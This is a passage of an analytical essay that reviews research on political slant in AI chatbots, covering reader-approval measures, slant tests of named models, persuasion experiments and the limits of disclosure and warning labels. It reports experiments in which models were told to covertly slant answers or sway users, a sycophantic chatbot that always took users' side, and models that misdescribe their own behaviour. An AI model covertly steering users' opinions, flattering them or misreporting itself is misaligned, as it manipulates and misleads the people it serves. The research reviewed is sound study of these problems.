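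The two sides rated Grok's ordinary replies almost equally, but both preferred the balanced reply, as with draft C. GPT's ordinary replies had the widest gap of the five between the two sides' ratings. Readers rated the balanced reply only about 0.06 lower than a reply that argued their own side, which should reassure a company that expects partisans to abandon a balanced assistant.

However, the approval was lukewarm. If every reader had ticked "agree", the average would be 0.75. Stray and colleagues stress that every issue had at least one reply that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. The balanced reply also had an advantage, because the researchers built it from the same two sides they had used to group the readers. It could still have failed, for example if GPT had chosen weak arguments for one side.

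On some issues, readers disliked seeing the other side at all. When they got the balanced reply instead of the one that favored their own side, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. One participant wrote about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

Readers agreed with the statement "This AI response is fair" almost as often for the balanced reply as for the one that argued only their own side, with a drop of 2% at most. Liberals, for example, tended to find the liberal case alone about as fair as both cases together. One side's opinion that a reply is fair is therefore weak evidence that it is fair unless the other side agrees, which is a good argument for the definition.

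Stray and colleagues group readers by their position on each issue instead of by party, so a Democrat who favours the death penalty belongs with its other supporters. This makes sense, because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers on the study's four issues, and opinions on the death penalty followed the liberal-conservative divide only loosely.

### A slant that both parties saw

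A year earlier the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had asked readers which party a reply favoured, a different question from whether they approved of it. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared anonymous replies from different models and judged whether each was slanted and in which direction. The researchers then averaged the judgments for each model.

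*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers judged nearly all the models' replies to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in seven. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which was the weakest. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that when the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the furthest left, and Democrats still saw a left slant in three of the five main models.

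The Democrats' ratings are the best evidence of slant because Democrats saw a slant in their own favour. Psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them. That effect may explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but it can't explain the Democrats' ratings.

Agreement between the parties also makes the result depend less on who took part. Suppose Republicans give a model an average rating of −0.3, where negative numbers mean left, and Democrats give it −0.1. Any mixture of the two groups will rate the model left of zero on average. If Democrats gave it +0.1 instead, a sample that was three-quarters Democratic would give an average of zero, and the model would look neutral.

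Readers could also point to a one-sided choice of arguments in the text. The reply on the death penalty from Alibaba's model argued for abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. Readers saw less slant in the new replies and rated them higher in quality, and the perceived slant fell most among Republicans. On the death penalty, Google's model now gave strong arguments for both sides and described the states as still divided. The neutral replies also used words like "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, and some of the improvement may come from this softer tone. Debevc and colleagues found that a softer tone can leave a political lean intact.

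Readers in every political group gave higher quality ratings to replies they considered unslanted. Hall takes this to mean that Americans don't want an assistant that echoes their politics. He may well be right, but the same readers gave both ratings, and someone who thinks a reply is good for other reasons may be less likely to call it slanted.

Hall and his colleagues also found that language models' judgments of slant often differ from those of real readers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests use language models as graders, so a high score is weak evidence that the public will see a model as fair. The disagreement doesn't prove the graders wrong, since readers can be mistaken too.

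### Eighty per cent or sixteen

In June 2026 the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*, which built on the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. The Post did not use readers' ratings. It gave the questions to six models and labelled each reply according to whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of each model's replies that had only left-leaning arguments:

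| Model | Developer | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its replies. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only right-leaning arguments in one reply. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", took the left-leaning side twelve times as often as the right-leaning one.

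Eight months earlier OpenAI had found little political bias in its own models. Much of the difference comes from the Post's instructions, which told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two of the models and removed these conditions in turn. The share of replies with only left-leaning arguments fell each time.

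| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For the last row, the writer kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. Most Republicans reject such conquests, so a model that argues only against conquest isn't taking the Democrats' side.

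The word limit doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's reply, because Gemini had the same limit. This 22-word reply would have fitted, with two arguments for each side: "Executions risk killing innocent people and cost more than life imprisonment, but supporters say they deter murder and give victims' families justice." It still isn't neutral, since it states the first two arguments as facts and attributes the other two to supporters. The Post found that most of the models dropped the right-leaning arguments first when they had so little room.

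OpenAI's test, by contrast, let the models answer at normal length. A courteous reply with only left-leaning arguments would count fully against a model in the Post's test, but might show only one of OpenAI's five kinds of bias. OpenAI's exemption for questions without several legitimate viewpoints has much the same effect as leaving out fringe questions. The tests also used different models, since GPT-5.5 came out after OpenAI's study. Both procedures can be sound, but the Post's 80% figure is for very short answers, so it is a poor guide to what most users see.

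The LessWrong post does report a left-leaning slant in GPT-5.5, however. Its writer had two newer models rescore the replies to the non-fringe questions for any preference between the sides. They found some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies and 29.5% of Claude's. When it had more room to answer, GPT-5.5 usually included the right-leaning arguments but gave them less weight. Much of the slant therefore shifted from which arguments it included to how it presented them. The writer is openly hostile to Trump's complaints about AI and relied on grader models. However, the code and data are published, and these figures go against the post's main argument.

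### When readers dislike the accurate answer

Readers' ratings of slant don't measure accuracy. Hall told Harrison that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. Some of the Post's labels raise this problem. There is good evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm, and Republicans used to cite it proudly, but a reply that reports it today may be labeled left-leaning.

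Maximum equal approval can favor a misleading answer. Suppose the question is whether capital cases cost more than life imprisonment, and every audit has found that they do, but many supporters of the death penalty believe the opposite. Draft A reports the audits, and 80% of opponents and 40% of supporters approve. Draft B says that costs vary and experts disagree, and 60% of each side approves. The rule selects B. If most people on both sides shared the false belief, an accurate reply might get less approval than a misleading one from both sides.

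Stray and colleagues reply that their definition is for disputes about values, and that few real controversies are purely factual. They also expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards accuracy, though they say this is untested. In the example, opponents do object, and approve of B 20 points less than A. But supporters approve of B 20 points more, so the rule still picks B, and readers' objections can keep models accurate only if enough readers know the facts.

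A sensible remedy would be to check accuracy first, then use readers' ratings to choose among the replies that pass. On the cost of executions, the accuracy check would eliminate B. On whether to abolish the death penalty, many replies would pass, including most of the hundred balanced selections of arguments in the earlier example. Ratings could help a developer choose among these, which a rule about counting arguments could not do. People would still disagree about which facts are settled, but their disagreements would be about evidence.

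Another objection is that equal approval treats the sides as equals when one has much more power. Stray and colleagues answer that the rule usually helps smaller groups. Suppose 80% of the public is on one side. A reply approved by 90% of that side and 10% of the minority would please 74% of everybody, while a reply approved by 60% of each side would please only 60%. The first reply would win a simple popularity contest, but the second wins under maximum equal approval, which gives each member of the minority four times as much weight as each member of the majority. This is a good answer where the weaker side is also the smaller one, but the rule does nothing for a large group with little power.

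The best argument for relying on readers is legitimacy. Stray and colleagues draw on the study of mediation for the idea that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust. They prefer one source that everyone trusts to separate sources trusted by rival groups. If half the country rejects an assistant that everyone had been using, the two halves may end up with different assistants and fewer facts in common. In Stray and colleagues' data, readers who approved of a reply were more likely to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again.

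Distrust also makes accurate answers less useful. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party made its corrections less persuasive. Because the message changed only the model's reputation, a hostile politician could presumably do the same to an assistant with perfect ratings. Both of the large reader studies showed replies without naming the model, which keeps such attacks from distorting the ratings, but people who approve of an anonymous reply may still distrust it when it comes from ChatGPT or Grok.

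## Experiments on what readers come to believe

A person can call a reply fair and still change their opinion after reading it. To measure such changes, researchers randomly assign people to different accounts or models, then compare the groups' opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did this with short histories in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, so their experiment bears directly on the historians' argument.

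### Two events, four accounts

The researchers picked two events that mattered at the time but few Americans know much about. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 people stopped work for five days. In 1968 a coalition of student groups called the Third World Liberation Front began campaigning around San Francisco for courses on the histories of ethnic minorities. As a result, many universities set up ethnic studies departments.

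The 1,912 participants resembled the US population in age, education, politics and several other respects. Each read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, lightly edited for length, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and gave it no political instructions. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. All four versions were factually accurate.

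Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

Two accounts of the strike could differ and both pass a fact-check, like the two Dust Bowl books that Cronon compared. One writer could report that Seattle's workers walked out to support shipyard workers seeking better pay, and that for five days they kept hospitals supplied and ran kitchens that served thousands of meals. Another could report that the unions shut down a city of 300,000 people little more than a year after the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia, that families stocked up on food, and that the strike ended without raising anyone's pay.

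Shu and colleagues call the differences between their versions framing, but the versions probably differ in their selection of facts too. The procedure ensured only that every version answered the same few factual questions, so other facts could appear in some versions and not in others.

### How far opinions moved

| Version | Average opinion, 1 to 5 | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (d) |
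|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores spread. For the default version, d = 0.14, which means its readers' scores overlap almost completely with those of Wikipedia readers. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference. For the liberal version, the figure is about 58%. The default version's rise of 0.1 in the average is the same as if one reader in ten moved by a whole point and the other nine did not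 move.

The paper makes the default result sound larger than it is by describing it as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, called the effects modest and told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought there was a good chance of finding nothing. He also expects that summaries of famous events, such as the September 11 attacks, would have had no effect, because most people already have firm opinions about them.

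The comparison between the two slanted versions is the most informative because it doesn't depend on whether Wikipedia is neutral. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly d = 0.4, after reading accurate accounts of the same events by the same model. This gap shows that accurate text can shift opinion in either direction, so even a perfectly accurate model may not be neutral in its effect on readers.

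### Was the default version slanted?

The evidence that GPT-4o's default summaries shift opinion is weaker. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant difference between the default summaries and Wikipedia in any group. The liberal summaries moved each group by about 0.2 points, while the conservative summaries significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17 points.

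Smaller samples could explain why an effect appeared overall but not within the groups. About 480 people read each version, so an ideological group would have had perhaps 160 readers per version, too few to detect a shift of 0.1 reliably. But the researchers also ran Bayesian tests, which can give evidence that an effect is absent, not just fail to detect one, and these gave moderate support for no effect in each group. The default version may also have happened to get slightly more liberal readers, which would raise its average without anyone changing their mind. The default result is therefore suggestive, and a second experiment could easily overturn it.

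Wikipedia is also a debatable baseline. Its editors choose facts and words too, and the researchers say elsewhere that they don't consider any source unbiased. The midpoint between the scores of readers of the liberal and conservative versions is about 3.52. Readers of the default version were about 0.05 points to the left of it, and readers of Wikipedia were about the same distance to the right. The midpoint is no more authoritative than Wikipedia, since GPT-4o may write less forceful conservative histories than liberal ones, but the comparison shows how much a judgment that an account is slanted depends on the baseline.

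Both events were also campaigns by the left. A writer who takes the main characters' point of view will sound liberal about a strike but might sound conservative about a tax revolt. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4o summarise a wider range of events, including anti-union protests and race riots against black Americans. The default summaries still tended towards liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian, so sympathy with the main characters alone is a less likely explanation. However, this check did not measure readers' opinions or cover the models that have replaced GPT-4o.

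### What readers learned

Readers of the default version may have become more liberal partly because they took in more of what they read. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested how many facts people remembered from AI summaries and from human writing. In their first study, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts at the University of Washington. The second study used both events and the same four kinds of text, and its final sample was also 1,912 people, so it appears to be the same experiment with a different outcome measured.

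In both studies, readers of the default AI summaries answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). This effect was more than three times the size of the default summaries' effect on opinion. The AI text had shorter sentences and scored as more readable than Wikipedia. The researchers gave ChatGPT an advantage in the first study by telling it which facts the quiz would cover, but they did not do so in the second.

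Better recall could shift opinion even if the text has no slant, since readers who remember why the strikers walked out may sympathise with them more than readers who have forgotten. But recall alone can't explain the other results. Readers of the conservative version also knew more than readers of Wikipedia, and slightly more than readers of the other two AI versions, yet their opinions moved to the right.

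A history teacher who quizzed students on these texts would find nothing wrong with the slanted ones. Students who read either slanted text would score higher than those who read Wikipedia, and would come away with different views about strikes. Karell and colleagues conclude that accurate but politicised text could be an effective way to spread a chosen set of facts.

### Conversations with slanted models

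People using a chatbot can ask questions and object to the answers, which might make them harder to sway. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about subjects few people have opinions on. These included covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against trading in illegally taken wildlife. The researchers instructed the model to be liberal, conservative or neutral without telling the participants.

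About 81% of participants opened by asking what the topic was, as they might ask a search engine. Their opinions still tended to follow the model's slant, even when it went against their own party. For example, Democrats' odds of moving further towards a conservative proposal were about 2.7 times as high when they talked to the conservative model as when they talked to the neutral one.

In a second task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model's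 responses included the phrase "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal model's included "a more equitable society". Nearly every mayor wants both of these things, so a reader would have little reason to object to either phrase.

The neutral model, which declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass questionnaire, also changed people's opinions. On subjects that liberals usually support, it shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so much that the liberal model had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people lack firm party cues on such obscure subjects. A plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking may also make the law sound like a good idea.

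Other experiments also found that slanted answers can move opinion. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found that AI search results favouring or opposing ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference, strongly affected people's views of it. People who already knew about the system moved less. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a Cornell experiment with AI that leaned left on the death penalty and right on fracking. Participants' views shifted in the AI's direction on each issue, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. But when *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) gave people the same facts with either a pacifist or a fiscally conservative emphasis, some of them moved away from the position that the emphasis favoured.

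### Models that nobody told to take a side

In all of these conversational studies, the model had been deliberately slanted. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether people also follow models that have a measurable lean but no instruction to argue for it. They first used survey questions to measure the political leanings of 43 models, then picked those with the most liberal and most conservative answers on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes.

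The 1,523 participants considered a proposal on each topic. Except in the control condition, they had a three-minute conversation with a model before saying whether they supported the proposal. Some of the models were told to argue for one side, and others were told only to stay on topic.

Models instructed to argue for a side moved support towards it by 10.6 percentage points compared with uninstructed models. The uninstructed models had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a model told to present both sides had no detectable effect either. The study's average effect across all models, 3.5 points, comes from the models instructed to argue.

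This is the best evidence so far against the idea that ordinary slant changes voters' views without their noticing. GPT-4o's default histories had an effect of d = 0.14. An effect that large would change the odds of supporting a proposal by a factor of about 1.3, and the uninstructed models' results rule out a shift of that size on these four topics. Both findings can be true if people's views on gun control are harder to change than their views on a strike they have never heard of.

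The uninstructed models may also have shown little of their lean in conversation. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side that their survey answers had predicted, compared with 60% for the instructed models. Chance would produce 50% if every conversation ended on one side or the other. Aldahoul and colleagues also put 883 political questions from real ChatGPT users to five other models, and a panel of three grader models judged between 64% and 80% of each model's replies to be neutral. A model can therefore answer a questionnaire like a strong Democrat and still say little that would sway most users. The experiment can't show what would happen with a model whose ordinary replies favored one side.

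### Whether small effects add up

In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell says that the effects of AI histories "could compound" in people who use chatbots often. The longest relevant experiment gives this idea little support, although it tested deliberate slant. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. With some of them, it slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed.

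After eight weeks their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of these users had even one conversation that mentioned it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

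A chatbot's slant can have more influence when people ask it about a subject directly. In the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Those given a favourable account of social media became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable towards it than those given a balanced account, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So the people most exposed to a chatbot's slant are probably those who ask it about politics, particularly about subjects that are new to them. An ordinary slant could also shift people's views slightly on dozens of subjects, which an experiment on one policy would not detect.

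### Should an answer leave opinions unchanged?

If accurate answers can change minds, a developer might decide that a neutral model should avoid changing them. Whether or not that aim is desirable, any change has to be measured against a baseline. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions only after the reading and had no comparison group that read nothing, so their experiment can't show whether Wikipedia changed its readers' opinions. A reader who had never heard of the Seattle strike had no opinion of it to preserve, and any account would have given her a first one.

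An unchanged opinion is not always a good result, either. The published version of DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* explains that they chose six economic misconceptions that did not all suit the same party, but correcting one could still reduce support for a policy. In 1935, a history of Reconstruction could have left most white Americans' opinions unchanged only by omitting what Du Bois had written. Such a history would have had a neutral effect on those readers while helping the side that was already winning.

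A weaker aim would be for the changes to cancel out, with as many readers moving left as right. But this would penalise an honest answer whenever the evidence favours one side. It could also hide polarisation, since a model that made every liberal more liberal and every conservative more conservative might leave the average unchanged.

Still, a model's effect on readers' beliefs matters. A reader who changes her mind because she learned that the strikers kept the hospitals supplied has a reason that she can state and others can check. If she changes it because the model opened with underpaid workers rather than a paralysed city, she may not know why, and she might have moved the other way if the model had begun differently. Developers have good reason to reduce this second kind of influence.

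The line between informing people and influencing them isn't sharp, because choosing which true facts to mention also influences people. But experiments can help to find it. Developers could give different groups accounts with identical facts that differ only in order and wording, so that any gap between the groups' opinions would come from framing alone. They could also have people read an ordinary reply and then the best accurate case for the other side. If most readers promptly changed their minds again, the first reply probably left out something they needed to know. An answer could do well on both tests and still change many people's opinions.

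## Stating a perspective openly instead of claiming to have none

If every account has a standpoint, the author could tell readers what it is. Beard recommended something close to this in *Written History as an Act of Faith*. He thought historians could evade the problem for their own comfort, or they could examine their frame of reference, clarify it and enlarge it by learning more. He followed his own advice in the address when he said he expected a future of collectivist democracy and added that this was a guess, based partly on long trends and partly on faith in mankind. Anyone who then read his economic history of the Constitution could allow for his standpoint.

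Disclosure is a smaller part of this remedy than the work historians do to broaden their own frame before they write. Someone who announces a narrow frame and keeps it narrow has skipped the harder part. Beard also expected this work to be unpopular, and he repeated Henry Adams's warning that historians would have to do it under the eyes of the church, the state, property and labour. An AI company that admitted a political lean today would have to worry about the state, since Trump's order calls for neutral models.

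### Howard Zinn takes a side

Howard Zinn, a historian and anti-war activist, was much more open about his standpoint than most historians. In *A People's History of the United States* (1980), he announced he would tell the story of Columbus from the viewpoint of the Arawaks, the people Columbus found in the Caribbean, and that of the Constitution from the viewpoint of the slaves. He admitted this made the book biased, but it did not trouble him because he thought nearly all other history books leaned heavily the other way.

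One of those books was Morison's popular biography of Columbus. Morison wrote plainly that the policy Columbus began ended in genocide, but he gave this one sentence and spent most of the book admiring Columbus as a great sailor. Zinn conceded that Morison had not lied or left the killing out. He objected, fairly, to the framing, because mentioning the killing and moving on taught readers that it didn't matter much.

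Zinn's critics objected to his arguments and evidence, not to his openness about taking a side. Michael Kazin, himself on the left, argued in 2004 that Zinn had turned American history into a fable of wicked elites and virtuous people, and so could not explain why most Americans had accepted the system he condemned. In 2012 Sam Wineburg, who studies how people learn history, checked Zinn's evidence for suggesting that black Americans were widely indifferent or hostile to the Second World War. Zinn had relied on three quotations and did not mention draft records showing that few black men had evaded service.

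Zinn's declaration would not have helped a reader notice that omission. Someone who knows that an author sides with the oppressed can guess which way he leans, but not which records he has ignored. Zinn's defence also depended on readers already knowing the usual story. A student whose only history book is Zinn's has nothing to balance it against, and the same is true of someone who relies on a single chatbot.

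### What an assistant could disclose

AI companies already disclose a lot about their intentions. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, Anthropic publishes its constitution and the system prompts of its own Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. Readers can see what each company asked for. In July 2025, some noticed a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI deleted it after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". But a published prompt doesn't show what a model absorbed from its training text, and businesses that build on a model may keep their own prompts private.

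An assistant could also say in its answer which considerations it covered and which it left out. After a reply about the death penalty, it might add that it covered wrongful convictions, cost, deterrence and victims' families, but left out racial disparities and the practice of other countries for lack of room. Readers would then know what to ask for next, which they can't learn from any rulebook. Assistants will usually do this when asked, but seldom otherwise.

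Language models state an opinion when asked less often than one might expect. OpenAI counts a model's personal political views as bias, and *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, says it has no political orientation. Grok 4.6, by contrast, reached a verdict in nearly every reply when Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, had users ask for help with contested questions, but it presented the verdict as its own view in only about 1% of replies. Users may mistake a verdict that isn't presented as the model's own view for the state of the evidence.

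A company can also sell a model as partisan, as Gab does with Arya. Several such models would give people a choice of perspectives, which is the idea behind Fisher and colleagues' "neutrality through diversity". But the label reflects what the company intended, and the model may behave differently. In the Washington Post's test, half of Arya's replies contained only left-leaning arguments, so a conservative who trusted the label would have been misled about the slant of what he was reading.

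### Partisan sites in election answers

Chatbots rarely labelled partisan sources in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, although this seems like the easiest kind of disclosure because a website has an owner and a record. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections, using prompts that involved twelve partisan sites posing as local news, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

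Two of the publications covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind *The Alaska Navigator*. A voter could not tell from either publication's name who was behind it.

The chatbots' rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With so few answers per chatbot, most of the smaller gaps between the others could be due to chance. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more often. Because NewsGuard built its prompts around these sites, the combined 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

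NewsGuard also sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so the company gains if people worry about unlabelled sources. That is a reason to want a second test, and the US broadcaster NPR soon ran one on a different group of sites. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT was picking up these sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. One of the sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

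NPR could not find out who ran the sites, which shows how hard labelling can be. An assistant could still say that the owner is unknown and that every story concerns one candidate. State-owned media are easier to label, and chatbots cite them often. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

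Partial labelling can make matters worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on only some items make people find the others more credible, even after someone explains the labelling policy to them. If an assistant marked *The Alaska Navigator* as partisan and left the *Kalamazoo Beacon* unmarked, readers might well trust the *Beacon* more than before.

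### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is supposed to let people discount what they hear. Researchers have studied this most closely with conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains by giving bad advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this.

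*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest backfired. Advisers inflated their figures more when the guessers knew about the conflict, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Advisers therefore earned more than they did without disclosure, and guessers earned less. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports much the same result from a similar experiment with Pittsburgh house prices. Some advisers probably exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Others may have felt that a warning made bias acceptable, and participants in a follow-up study judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

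In another experiment, advisers could win a prize only if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. Without disclosure, 52% of people who received the bad advice followed it. When the adviser had to disclose the conflict of interest, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. These people reported that refusing would have felt like accusing the adviser.

The evidence on how disclosure affects people who receive advice is mixed, however. When Sunita Sah repeated the 2011 study in 2019, she found little or no sign that disclosure had made recipients less accurate. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) accepts that laboratory experiments disagree, but argues that those with encouraging results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

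Some of this doesn't apply to a chatbot. ChatGPT gains nothing if a user turns against the death penalty, and few users would worry about insulting it. But users would still have trouble discounting a disclosed bias, because "This model leans left" doesn't tell them how different the answer would have been without the lean. A company might also feel less need to fix a slant it had announced, though nobody seems to have tested this.

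### Warnings about slanted chatbots

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for AI. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that researchers had instructed to change participants' minds. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much their views changed and did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

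In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, which resembles disclosing a perspective. This made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that people became more careful in general rather than correcting for a particular lean.

The direction of the bias did matter in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions. Their strongest message about bias against the reader's party reduced persuasion by 28%, significantly more than a message about bias in no particular direction. But the people in this experiment were resisting corrections. The share who fully gave up their misconception was 34% without a message and 22% with the strongest one, and readers who saw that message also argued more. A warning about a source's politics applies to everything the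 source says, including what it gets right.

Other warnings have hardly worked. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise.

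In the Cornell experiment where AI leaned left on the death penalty and warnings also failed, autocomplete suggested slanted words while people typed their own essays. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved, according to Scientific American. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that in the earlier experiment with covertly slanted chatbots, noticing the bias did not protect people from its influence.

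These experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but the results fit fairly well with the idea that warnings help more when readers can see what to resist. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued openly against people's views, whereas flattery and autocomplete don't look like arguments. Ordinary slant in a chatbot's reply, such as a missing consideration or a sympathetic opening, is more like autocomplete. If this explanation is right, warnings help least with this less visible kind of influence, which most needs disclosing.

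### Asking a model about itself

An assistant that describes its own leaning also has to describe it correctly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with what they did (0.04). When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so they seem to have been describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves. They also described themselves more favourably than they described other AI systems.

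None of these tests concerned politics, but models that can't predict whether they will give in to a user probably can't accurately report a slight lean on immigration either.

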